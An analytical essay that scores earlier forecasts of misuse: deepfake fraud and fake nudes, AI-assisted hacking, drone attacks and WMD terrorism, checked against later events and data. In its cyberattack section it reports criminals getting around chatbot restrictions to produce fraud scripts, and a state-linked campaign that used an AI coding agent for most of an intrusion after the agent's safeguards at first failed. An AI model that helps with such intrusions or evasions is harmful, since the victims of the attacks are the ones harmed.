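The most careful forecast about fraud is *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In each of ten scenarios, Bateman adds synthetic media to an existing crime and considers whether criminals would gain enough to change their methods. Few of the election warnings included that comparison.

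In four of the scenarios (identity theft, impostor scams, extortion and payment fraud), the fake reaches a chosen victim privately, for example by phone. The other six involve fakes released to the public to move a share price, start a bank run, crash a market, invent a government decision or flood a regulator with comments from people who do not exist. Bateman rightly thought that private fakes had received too little attention.

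Bateman's forecast about payment fraud had a precedent. In 2019 thieves apparently cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded a British subordinate to wire $243,000, although nobody has published a recording that proves the voice was synthetic. Bateman thought criminals might go further and put fake faces into live video calls, where a poor picture would hide the flaws. In 2024 a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup authorised a transfer of about $25 million, roughly 100 times the 2019 loss, after a video call in which, according to Raza, every other participant was synthetic. A victim who had read Bateman's scenario would have recognised the method, whether the thieves animated the faces live or prepared the footage beforehand.

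Bateman was more doubtful about scams against families. Cloning a relative's voice would help a fraudster who had studied the family, but studying a family takes work, so such scams would "likely remain less common" than calls in which a stranger simply claims to be the grandchild. Raza, by contrast, treats voice-clone calls to families as one of the main harms of deepfakes and says they outnumber cases like Arup's. Both can be right, because calls to families could make up most voice-clone fraud and still be a minority of all fraud against families. The FBI's figures fit this, since under 3% of complaints in the category that includes false family emergencies mention AI.

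In 2020, Bateman said that reports of scammers cloning relatives' voices were unverified. They are still hard to verify because investigators would need a recording of the call, and few people record their calls.

On extortion, Bateman pointed out that a single social media photo was enough to make a fake sex video, so criminals could automate the whole scheme. But Bateman thought a major shift was unlikely because a bluffing email was cheaper and needed little skill. AI comes up in 2% of the FBI's extortion complaints, so Bateman's forecast about the amount of AI extortion looks sound. The scenario doesn't cover children, however. Northumbria University's *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes offenders who turn innocent photos of children into explicit images and use them for blackmail. A 14-year-old is less likely than a bank customer to file a complaint with the FBI, so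 the 2% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens to children.

The public scenarios have produced much less. Bateman judged that none of the ten scenarios seriously threatened the stability of a healthy economy, and the closest thing to a market crash has been the brief dip in share prices after the fake Pentagon picture of 2023. Overall, the forecasts have a good record. They don't include probabilities, but data could at least refute the claim that cloned-voice scams on families will stay less common than simpler ones.

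### The University College London ranking

In February 2019, University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police, defence and government to rank crimes that AI might assist. The university announced the results in *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), which lists 20 crimes that could occur over the next 15 years. Counted from the announcement, that period runs to 2035, so any score is provisional because crimes that have not happened yet still could.

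Small groups rated each crime on four qualities: the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. They placed the crimes on a bell-shaped grid with room for only a few at either end. The organisers averaged and standardised the ratings, then combined them:

severity = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping, harm + profit)

Because severity was the smaller of the two sums, a crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank high. For example, a crime that got 2 for feasibility and −1.5 for damage had a severity of −1.5.

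The table compares the six crimes of most concern and the six of least concern with the record so far. Impersonation ranked first overall and forgery last. The phishing entry draws on *AI Crime* (Maras, 2026), a paper for the United Nations crime research institute. The paper describes criminals getting around chatbots' restrictions to produce fraud scripts and fake websites.

| Concern | Crime | Record by December 2026 |
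|---|---|---|
| High | Impersonation by audio or video | Happened as described (Arup) |
| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | Has not happened, as far as is publicly known |
| High | Phishing tailored to each victim | Happened at least in part (AI-written scripts and fake sites) |
| High | Disrupting systems that AI controls | No known case on the scale imagined, such as widespread power failures |
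| High | Large-scale blackmail | Happened in another form (fake nudes instead of secrets mined from data) |
| High | AI-written fake news | Happened as described (Iranian articles under invented names) |
| Low | Exploiting bias in algorithms | Already common in 2019, so hard to score |
| Low | Burglar robots | Has not happened, as far as is publicly known |
| Low | Evading detection by AI | Too loosely defined to score |
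| Low | AI-written fake reviews | Happened as described (the US regulator banned them in 2024) |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | Happened in another form, on a generous reading |
| Low | Forged art or music | Happened as described (AI songs sold in 2023 as leaked Frank Ocean tracks) |

Four of the top six have happened in some form, and so have three of the bottom six, so the ranking did little to separate what would happen from what would not. But it also weighed damage, and forgery probably deserves its place at the bottom, since whoever bought a fake Frank Ocean song lost only some money.

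The delegates took stalking to mean using software to track a person's movements and online activity, and they grouped it with other abuse in coercive relationships. The closest match among the documented cases is people faking nudes of someone they know, which has the same kind of target but uses a different method. A strict scorer would say the delegates did not forecast that harm. None of the 20 crimes, as the organisers described them, involves making fake sexual images of anyone, although by February 2019 people had been making them for more than a year and the word "deepfake" came from that practice.

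The reason for the low rank is more instructive than the rank. The organisers accepted that stalking could be extremely damaging, but rated its harm low because each offence concerned one person and had "no meaningful scope for operating at scale". Total harm, however, has three factors:

total harm = number of offenders × victims per offender × harm per victim

A single phishing gang can have 100,000 victims, but so can an undressing app with 100,000 users who each target one person, and the harm to each victim is usually much worse than a stolen password. The delegates looked for scale in the number of victims per offender and overlooked the number of offenders. DeepNude appeared four months after they met. If its creators' figure is right and each user undressed just one woman, the app had about 95,000 victims in its first month.

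### Failures of imagination and failures of weight

A forecaster can fail to imagine a harm, or imagine it but give it too little weight. More brainstorming or a wider range of participants may add a missing harm to the list, but won't help if the harm was already there and ranked so low that nobody acted on it.

| Forecast | Verdict | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chesney and Citron: most victims of fake sex videos will be female | Happened as described | Children as offenders |
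| Chesney and Citron: blackmailers will use fakes | Happened as described | How often |
| Ajder and colleagues: undressing software will keep spreading | Happened as described | A big social network as the supplier |
| Bateman: criminals could use false faces in live calls to steal from companies | Happened as described | Any probability |
| Bateman: cloned-voice scams on families will stay less common than simpler ones | Holds so far | A date |

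Forecasters foresaw fake sexual images of women but gave them too little weight. Chesney and Citron had described them by 2018 and Deeptrace had counted them by 2019, yet political scenarios got most of the attention. Forecasters also gave too little weight to easy-to-use tools. Chesney and Citron expected "user-friendly" software to spread well beyond experts, and reports about DeepNude showed that it had.

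Failing to anticipate the offenders' age was closer to a failure of imagination. The forecasts mention blackmailers, fraudsters, business rivals, insiders and resentful former boyfriends, but no 14-year-olds. The case of the Discord user who made a deepfake of a girl from his high school was very similar, and someone might have asked what would happen when boys still at the school got the software. The offenders' age affects which precautions are sensible. The threat of prison may deter a professional blackmailer, but a boy who thinks he is playing a joke, and whose friends all have the app, is more likely to respond to a teacher who has explained beforehand how the pictures hurt the girl.

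Forecasters failed to anticipate Grok for a different reason. They assumed that abusive tools would come from the fringes, through shady websites and copied code, and that large platforms would take the pictures down. On X, the same company made the images, published them and supplied the audience, which sped up the whole process. Forecasters had expected fakes to spread fast once somebody had made one, but they hadn't foreseen how fast new ones could be made. A detection team or hotline that expects thousands of new images a month has no procedure for 200,000 a day.

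### Where the research went

Raza's count of research papers is the best available measure of how much weight computer scientists gave each threat. Forty keyword searches returned 13,159 records, and filtering by subject, citations and place of publication left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025. Software then scored the words in each title and abstract to assign the paper to a threat. Forty-nine papers, such as surveys and work on watermarks, were not about a particular threat. The remaining 389 divide as follows.

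| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images that people make of their peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes passed around in messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and video streams | 0 | 0% |

The 111 voice papers offer limited reassurance because nearly all of them test recordings after the fact, while a grandmother on the phone needs a warning within seconds. Raza also sorted 13 standard test collections that researchers use to compare detectors. Ten covered faces, three covered audio or audio and video together, and none covered peer-made sexual images or live calls.

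Raza did not check any of the labels against a hand-sorted set. The software broke ties in favour of the rarer threats, so any resulting bias runs against the paper's argument, and it marked only about 34 of the 438 papers as low-confidence. If all 34 had been put in the public-figure group by mistake, that group would still hold 62% of the 389. Raza gives a more cautious worst case of about half. The thin coverage of security conferences is a more serious weakness. Coverage is also thin for research on how people use computers, where someone studying abuse among teenagers would probably publish.

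The name of the largest category is also too specific. Its 276 papers all concern face manipulation, usually in video, but the label's reference to well-known victims is partly an assumption. Raza describes only two of the ten listed face collections as showing public figures or celebrities. Others show paid actors, or faces collected "in the wild". A researcher who trained a detector on paid actors wasn't necessarily thinking about public figures, and in principle the same detector could examine a fake sex video of a private person. In practice the distinction may not matter much, since detectors lose a lot of accuracy even when tested on a different face collection, and Raza found no paper that trained a detector on these collections and then tested it on sexual images of private people, live phone calls or messaging apps.

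Platform rules, education and policing may do more than detectors to reduce these harms, even if AI has greatly increased their scale, as Raza argues. A detector helps when the victim is deceived. An on-screen warning might have stopped the Arup employee from sending the $25 million. But a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her already knows it is fake, and they probably do too. She needs the picture removed and the classmates stopped from sharing it. Raza partly concedes this by calling for tools that help victims find and remove pictures, and for cooperation with platforms and hotlines. The count is therefore good evidence of neglect for fraud. For sexual imagery, a count of moderators, trained police officers and school programmes would be more informative, but nobody seems to have made one.

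### When the law responded

Lawmakers began earlier than the research count might suggest. Virginia extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to fakes in July 2019, a week after DeepNude went on sale. South Korea made it a crime to produce or distribute sexual deepfakes in 2020, but this did not prevent the school cases four years later. After those cases, in September 2024, its parliament also made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The United States followed in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once a victim asks.

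Most of these laws act on a person who has already made or shared a picture, or on the platform that hosts it. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" targets the tools. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), nearly seven and a half years after DeepNude. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that, without explicit consent, produces realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing the person in sexually explicit activities. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

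General-purpose image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. This rule suits the Grok case better than a ban on specialised apps would have, because Grok was never sold as an undressing tool. The ban fits the school cases less well. The AI Act has generally exempted people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law would probably have to deal with a teenager who used a copied program. The wording may also cause disputes, because many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok showed women in bikinis, and a court would have to decide whether those show "intimate parts".

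## Scoring forecasts about cyberattacks and drones

Officials were warning of catastrophic cyberattacks years before anyone made a deepfake. Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, gave the best-known warning in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), a speech to business executives in New York. Security Magazine quotes him as saying that states or violent extremist groups could mount an attack "as destructive as the terrorist attack on 9/11", equivalent to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". *Cyberattack threat at Pearl Harbor scale* (2012), in Physics Today, lists the power grid, the transport system, financial networks and government as possible targets. Panetta was reacting to a wave of attacks on American banks and another on the Saudi state oil company.

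### Cyber Pearl Harbor and cyberwar

Many specialists were unimpressed by Panetta's warning. The Brookings opinion piece *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* accused the Pentagon of regularly producing "panicky pronouncements". In *Why “Cyber Pearl Harbor” Won’t Be Like Pearl Harbor At All*, Husick and Turzanski (2012) took Panetta to mean simultaneous attacks on infrastructure combined with a physical attack, and thought the warning late and unrealistic.

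Earlier that year, the most thorough sceptic, Rid (2012), had defined cyberwar in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* as an act of force, carried out with malicious code, that is potentially lethal, instrumental (a means to some end) and political. Rid argued that this had never happened, was not happening and was unlikely to happen. Stone (2012), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, replied that an act of war can break things without killing anyone.

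Panetta named actors, targets and a scale, but gave no date and said only that an attack "could" happen. Rid gave a rough probability, "unlikely", but no date either. Neither forecast can be scored for accuracy, but later events show how close each came to being right.

| Event | Compared with Panetta's scenario | Compared with Rid's definition |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015: Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours | A state attacked a grid, on a far smaller scale | Political, only arguably lethal |
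| June 2017: Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which wiped computers in Ukraine and then at companies worldwide | Very costly (the White House estimated $10 billion), but no known deaths | Political, not lethal |
| February 2022: Russia disabled satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine | Came with a physical attack, but didn't paralyse the country | A small part of an ordinary war |
| By 2024: Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into American infrastructure | Right actor and targets, no destruction | Espionage, or preparation for sabotage |
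| June 2024: criminals disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals | Wrong actor and motive | Contributed to a death, but not political |

Panetta was right that states would break into infrastructure and that some would damage it. But no extremist group is known to have come close to the attack he described, and no state has caused deaths on the scale of September 2001. Rid's forecast has been more accurate. It can be disputed because of the word "potentially", since a December power cut in Ukraine could have killed someone even if it did not. But in 14 years no cyberattack has by itself looked much like a war. Muravska, who reviewed Rid's later book, wrote that Rid thought the real challenge was non-violent confrontation, which describes most of the state activity in the table.

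Rid's view of how difficult cyberattacks would be has proved less accurate. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) summarises his argument, which was based on Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Building Stuxnet took excellent intelligence and probably a great deal of money, so attacks seemed to be getting harder. But criminals soon found that they could profit from much cruder attacks on badly protected organisations.

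Those criminals mostly used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has called it the most pervasive cyber threat to British organisations. Ransomware fits neither side of the 2012 debate, because the attackers are not states or extremists and their aim is not political. It already existed in 2012, but it became much more profitable once Bitcoin gave criminals an easy way to collect payment. A forecaster who looked only at what hackers could break into would have missed that change.

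### The Malicious Use report, item by item

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the most ambitious early forecast of AI misuse. It had 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, and grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. One author, Rebecca Crootof, made the deepfake bet four months later. The paper covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It describes 19 kinds of attack under digital, physical and political security, and illustrates them with four short stories.

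The paper described these as "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and said that some might not happen even if they became possible. Its five-year deadline therefore applies to what the technology could do, and scoring actual harm at that deadline is a stricter test than the paper's claims require. It is still useful because readers wanted to know what to prepare for. The table covers seven of the 19 kinds of attack and two of the stories. An entry counts as having happened if there is public evidence that somebody used the technology to harm people outside a laboratory or test. The first column of verdicts gives the position at the end of 2023, ten months after the deadline, because the NCSC assessed attackers' use of AI just afterwards.

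| Scenario | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researches victims and writes each a tailored phishing message | Happened in another form (AI helped with separate steps) | Unchanged (reports seldom show that the whole process was automatic) |
| AI finds software flaws for attackers | Has not happened, as far as is publicly known | Happened later |
| AI carries out most of a break-in | Has not happened, as far as is publicly known | Happened later |
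| Ransomware built with AI infects hundreds of millions of devices | Has not happened | Has not happened |
| Terrorists use commercial AI systems, such as drones, to deliver explosives | Happened in another form (people steered the drones) | Unchanged |
| A bomb in a cleaning robot kills a minister | Has not happened | Has not happened |
| One person attacks with many autonomous drones | Has not happened | Has not happened outside war, as far as is publicly known |
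| A state uses automated surveillance to suppress dissent | Happened as described (facial recognition in the Moscow metro) | Unchanged |
| A realistic fake video shows a leader making inflammatory remarks | Happened in another form (the crude Zelensky video) | Unchanged |

Four of the nine scenarios had happened in some form by the end of 2023, and six have now. The ratio of scenarios to actual harms was 2.25 then and is 1.5 today, which is good for a list that did not claim to be a forecast. The selection is small, though, and choosing nine others could give a different result.

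The general descriptions did better than the stories. In the ransomware story, a program called WannaLaugh makes tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each, for a total of at least 3 billion euros. Real gangs found it easier to demand large sums from a few organisations than small sums from many households. In the robot story, an assassin buys the same model of cleaning robot that a German ministry uses and has it follow the ministry's own robots into the building. It cleans unnoticed until it recognises the minister, then explodes. If each of five such steps had an even chance of working, the whole plan would work about 3% of the time, and an assassin has simpler options. The nearest real case is probably the killing of Iran's leading nuclear scientist in 2020, reportedly by Israeli agents with a remote-controlled machine gun that used AI to correct its aim. It doesn't count as a match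 because both the weapon and the target differ from the story.

The 19 kinds of attack do not include making fake sexual images, although people had been posting such videos for some months. The University College London delegates also left this out a year later.

The authors also predicted more broadly that AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets, which now looks very accurate. The evidence is mixed on their prediction that AI-assisted attacks would be especially effective, finely targeted and hard to trace. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that current tools search exhaustively and cheaply but are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Using a commercial AI model can also make an attacker easier to trace, because the company that runs the model can read the attacker's instructions.

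### How the verdict on AI hacking changed

When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the only publicly known hacking with AI was done by researchers looking for weaknesses to fix. The program that won a 2016 contest run by an American defence agency had done poorly against human experts. But 62% of the people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. That figure is the share who said yes, not a probability. No public evidence settled the matter within the year. Brundage and colleagues point out that a victim often can't tell whether AI, a simple script or a person was behind an attack, so the respondents may have been right without anyone being able to show it.

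The verdict on the forecast that AI would carry out most of a break-in depends heavily on when it is scored.

| Date of scoring | What was publicly known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Experiments by security researchers | Open |
| February 2023 | No documented case | Has not happened |
| November 2025 | One campaign against about 30 organisations | Happened later |
| 3 November 2026 | Many more software flaws found, but no matching rise in attacks | Happened later, apparently still rare |
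| 24 November 2026 | A "marked rise" in attacks since September | Happened later, and spreading |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first documented case. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for 80–90% of the work of breaking into networks and gathering data. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but the attackers breached only a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

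The percentage measures labour saved, not success. If people do only 10–20% of the work and their time is the limiting factor, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The evidence comes only from Anthropic's account of its own product, and the company has an interest in showing that it catches abuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also one of the 26 people who wrote the 2018 report. But the company also admitted that its safeguards had failed to stop the attackers at first, which makes pure self-promotion less likely.

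This case came two years and nine months after the five-year deadline. Mullins's 30% margin would have allowed a delay of only 18 months, so the forecast would have failed under that rule. It would have passed only with a margin of at least 55%.

### The autumn of 2026

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, with over a thousand patched in the Linux kernel in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reported a marked rise since September. The rise had therefore begun about two months before the warning, but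 anyone who scored the forecast on 3 November would have marked it wrong only because they did not yet have that information.

The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attacks had become faster, more persistent and less expensive, partly because of cheap open models. This agrees with the 2018 prediction about familiar attacks.

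Japan has the best data. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a paper by the country's Personal Information Protection Commission on recent leaks of personal data, gives the number of reports of unauthorised access the Commission received each month.

| Month of 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| October (to the 16th) | 830 |

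That is a fivefold rise, from about 10 reports a day in September to about 52 a day in October. The previous financial year had 1,256 reports, or three to four a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

*Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, describes many of the Japanese attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's table doesn't record whether an attack involved AI. The table may also count an incident twice, because a company and its contractor may both report it. If one contractor with 300 clients were breached and every client reported it, the October total would count that break-in about 300 times. The table also misses some incidents because it leaves out finance and telecommunications. One large breach doesn't explain the steady growth from May to September as easily, and that growth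 started before the autumn headlines could have made companies more willing to report.

The figures count all unauthorised access, not just the cases that involved AI, so if AI caused much of the increase, it is adding to the total harm.

The latest warning came on 5 December in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The FBI says the campaigns had begun by October and had targets in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) points out that the FBI named no victims or culprits, although another American agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that attackers were abusing a free security-testing tool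 within weeks of its July release, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

### How a cautious forecaster did

The NCSC's own forecasts got much of this right. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, looked two years ahead and estimated the benefit of AI separately for three groups of attackers and five stages of an attack. The NCSC's analysts expected novices to gain most in phishing and nothing in moving through a network once inside. They judged more advanced uses of AI "unlikely" before 2025, which was a good forecast, since the first documented campaign came in 2025. They seem to have been too cautious about skilled state hackers, for whom they expected only "minimal uplift" in moving through networks by early 2026. Anthropic's account suggests that AI was saving one such group a lot of work at that stage, though perhaps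 without making it more successful.

In May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC wrote that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means 25–35%, so the Brier score will be between 0.06 and 0.12 if no such attack happens and between 0.42 and 0.56 if one does. The forecast appears to be holding so far, since people still direct the known attacks. But "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the difference now matters. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Solving a test is not misuse,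 but the result suggests that advanced attacks may stop requiring skilled people within a year.

In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency has since forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The forecast is open until November 2028, and somebody should now write the rule for resolving it. The FBI already reports AI-assisted campaigns against infrastructure sectors around the world, so on a loose reading the forecast may have come true before it was made. A stricter rule might require an attack in Britain that interrupts a service such as water or electricity for a stated number of people, with published evidence that AI did a substantial part of the work.

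### Why exaggerated fear doesn't explain the record

AI hacking is a strong counterexample to discounting expert warnings about new threats, even though the record on elections alone might suggest that experts exaggerate. By early 2023, experts had warned for five years about both AI hacking and deepfakes that decide elections, and neither had a documented case. A sceptic who dismissed both warnings then would have been right about the deepfakes but badly wrong about AI hacking.

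The two cases differ in what limited the attackers. Propagandists were never short of convincing lies, so better fakes gained them little. Hackers were short of skilled labour, as Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018, and AI supplies some of that labour at low cost. Anyone could have drawn this distinction before the outcomes were known, although they could not have used it to predict the year.

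States also matter more for cyberattacks than for fake nudes or voice scams. A state-sponsored group ran the first documented campaign, and criminals seem to have followed within about a year. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% of them had links to states.

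The figure doesn't show that states are behind most cyberattacks, because a national agency focuses on the most serious cases, which probably involve spies more often than cases at the average small company do. The agency's staff also had to judge who was responsible. A dentist's office is still more likely to be attacked by a ransomware gang than by a state. But a water company would have been wrong to conclude from the deepfake record that it could worry less about foreign governments.

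### Drones in terrorism, crime and war

Forecasts about drones got the technology right but were less accurate about who would use it most. Brundage and colleagues feared that small groups and individuals would use cheap robots to cause harm from a distance, and that AI would let one person control many of them. Part of this was already happening when they wrote. Islamic State was dropping small explosives from hobby drones in Iraq and Syria, and Hamas had used drones too, though people steered all of these drones.

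Attacks of this kind continued. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near the Venezuelan president during a speech. From about 2020, Mexican criminal groups dropped explosives from drones on rivals, police and villages. But there has been no mass killing by drone in a Western city, the case that most worried officials there. A likely reason, which appears in the 2018 report, is that an attacker needs both a drone and a payload, and rich countries control explosives fairly well. Islamic State and the Mexican gangs already had explosives, so they needed only a cheap drone to deliver them.

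Armies have been by far the biggest users of small attack drones. Russia and Ukraine have made them by the million, and many of their methods resemble those of Islamic State on a vastly larger scale. Whether this confirms the forecasts depends on what counts as misuse. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) loosely defines malicious use as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which would include almost any act of war. A record of misuse needs a narrower definition.

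| Use of drones | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Islamic State bombs soldiers and civilians | Misuse |
| A Mexican gang bombs a village | Misuse |
| Ukrainian soldiers attack Russian tanks | Use in war |
| Russian soldiers hunt civilians in the streets of Kherson | Misuse, by an army |

Under the table's rule, any attack on civilians counts, as does any attack by a terrorist or criminal group. An army's attacks on military targets go in a separate list. The table includes the Kherson attacks because a rule based only on who flies the drone would leave them out. United Nations investigators concluded in 2025 that the Kherson attacks were crimes against humanity. People will disagree about rebel groups, so scorers should settle those cases before counting.

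Scorers should still record military use, even though it doesn't count as misuse. Armies pay for better drones, train thousands of pilots and work out tactics that anyone can watch online, and some of this will reach criminals after the war. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked several air bases at once. This was a military operation against military targets, but it came close to the 2018 scenario of a small group doing the damage of a large force, and a terrorist group could learn from it.

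### How long the forecasts looked wrong

| Forecast | How long it looked wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists will attack from the air with small drones | About 20 years from the first known plan | Cheap drones that steady themselves |
| AI will carry out most of a break-in | Nearly eight years from the 2018 report | Models able to do skilled work |
| Many attackers will use AI in this way | About ten months more | Free tools and cheap open models |
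| A cyber Pearl Harbor | 14 years so far | Nothing yet |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, probably made the first known plan to use drones for terrorism. In the 1990s it bought remote-controlled helicopters to spray nerve agent, but reportedly crashed them during practice. The cult had the motive and the money, but flying was too difficult. Brundage and colleagues note that drones were still unstable and hard to fly a decade before their paper. By 2016 a fighter with little training could buy one that hovered by itself.

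AI hacking followed a similar course, although the skill barrier fell first and the cost barrier soon after. A state-sponsored group that could already afford skilled hackers used AI to do more with them. Once free tools and cheap models were available, others could do the same.

Quiet years are weaker evidence against this kind of forecast than they seem. Suppose someone in 2018 thought there was a 50% chance that AI hacking would never amount to much, and otherwise gave it a 10% chance of arriving each year. Five quiet years would be certain if the threat was never coming and 59% likely (0.9⁵) if it was, so that person's confidence in the threat should fall from 50% to 37%. If they instead expected only a 1% chance each year until the technology matured, the same five years should lower their confidence only to 49%. Tracking the barrier directly, by testing each year how much of a break-in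 the best models could do, would have been more informative.

Panetta's scenario is different because lack of motive, rather than cost or skill, has probably prevented it. Russia has shown that it can cut off a country's electricity, and Volt Typhoon's presence in American networks suggests that China could at least try. Neither has had a good enough reason to attack the United States this way and risk retaliation. Unlike the price of a drone, a government's motives don't change gradually in one direction, and they could change within days if a war began. American agencies believe Volt Typhoon was preparing for such a war, and 14 years without one are poor evidence of what would happen during it.

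## Scoring forecasts about biological weapons, before and after language models

People who warn about biological attacks have often given a deadline, and sometimes odds, so their forecasts are easier to score than most warnings about deepfakes or hacking. The best-known forecast came in December 2008 from a commission the US Congress had set up to study terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Its report, *World at Risk*, said a terrorist attack with such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 was "more likely than not". Hundreds of news stories led with that sentence, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

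### The WMD Commission's five years

Mauroni's *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (2014), published a few days after the deadline, reported no such attack anywhere in the world, only hoaxes with harmless white powder and a few failed attempts to use ricin, a plant poison. Mauroni, who ran the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center, did not use the FBI's wider definition of a WMD, which includes explosives and any amount of chemical, biological or radiological material, and whether the forecast counts as wrong depends on which definition is used.

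| What counts | Closest case before the deadline | Verdict | Brier score at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many deaths from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | None | Has not happened | 0.30 |
| At least one death from such a weapon | Sarin attack at Khan al-Assal, Syria, March 2013 | Has not happened, unless rebels did it | 0.30 (0.20 if rebels did it) |
| Any use of a poison, even if it hurts nobody | Ricin letters to President Obama and others, April 2013 | Happened as described | 0.20 |
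| Any weapon that American law calls a WMD | Boston Marathon bombing, April 2013 | Happened as described | 0.20 |

The middle two cases are hard to score. The Syrian government blamed rebels for Khan al-Assal, but United Nations investigators later found that the sarin had the same hallmarks as the sarin used near Damascus that August, which probably came from the army's stockpile. The man who posted the ricin letters wanted to frame a rival, so a scorer would have to decide whether that was terrorism. The Boston case is easier because the weapon was a pressure cooker bomb, although prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction.

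The first rule is the fairest, because the commission's leaders later described their job as preventing "an act of mass lethality". A scorer who counts chemical attacks with few deaths could instead record "happened later", because Islamic State was using mustard gas in Syria by 2015.

"More likely than not" could mean anything above 50%. Read as 55%, it scores (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 if no attack counts and (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 if one does. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way, so whether the commission did slightly worse or slightly better than that depends on which attacks count.

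Comparing the forecast with a base rate is more informative. In the 25 years before the report, terrorists had killed ten or more people with a chemical or biological weapon once, when the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. One attack in 25 years is 4% a year, or 18% over five years, and a forecast of 18% would have scored 0.03. If we count every attack that killed at least one person, there were at least three: Tokyo, an earlier sarin attack by the same cult, and the anthrax letters of 2001. Three attacks in 25 years is 12% a year, or 47% over five years, which is close to the commission's figure. The commission was therefore badly overconfident about mass killings, but not about attacks that kill at least one person.

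### The condition in the forecast

The Cato Institute's commentary quoted the warning without its opening words, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The forecast would be void if the world had acted this way. But in *The Threat of Bioterrorism* (2011), an editorial written halfway through the five years, the commission's leaders recalled giving the United States a failing grade in January 2010 for its readiness to respond to a biological attack, and asked why the country was not making more progress. By their own account, governments had not acted decisively, so the forecast should count.

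In the forecast's defense, the failing grade concerned treating victims rather than preventing an attack. Governments did more about prevention, for example by securing nuclear material after a summit in 2010, but the commission thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one. Mauroni doubted that policy deserved the credit. He suggested that the campaign against al Qaeda may have disrupted terrorists' plans, or that terrorists were never very interested or capable.

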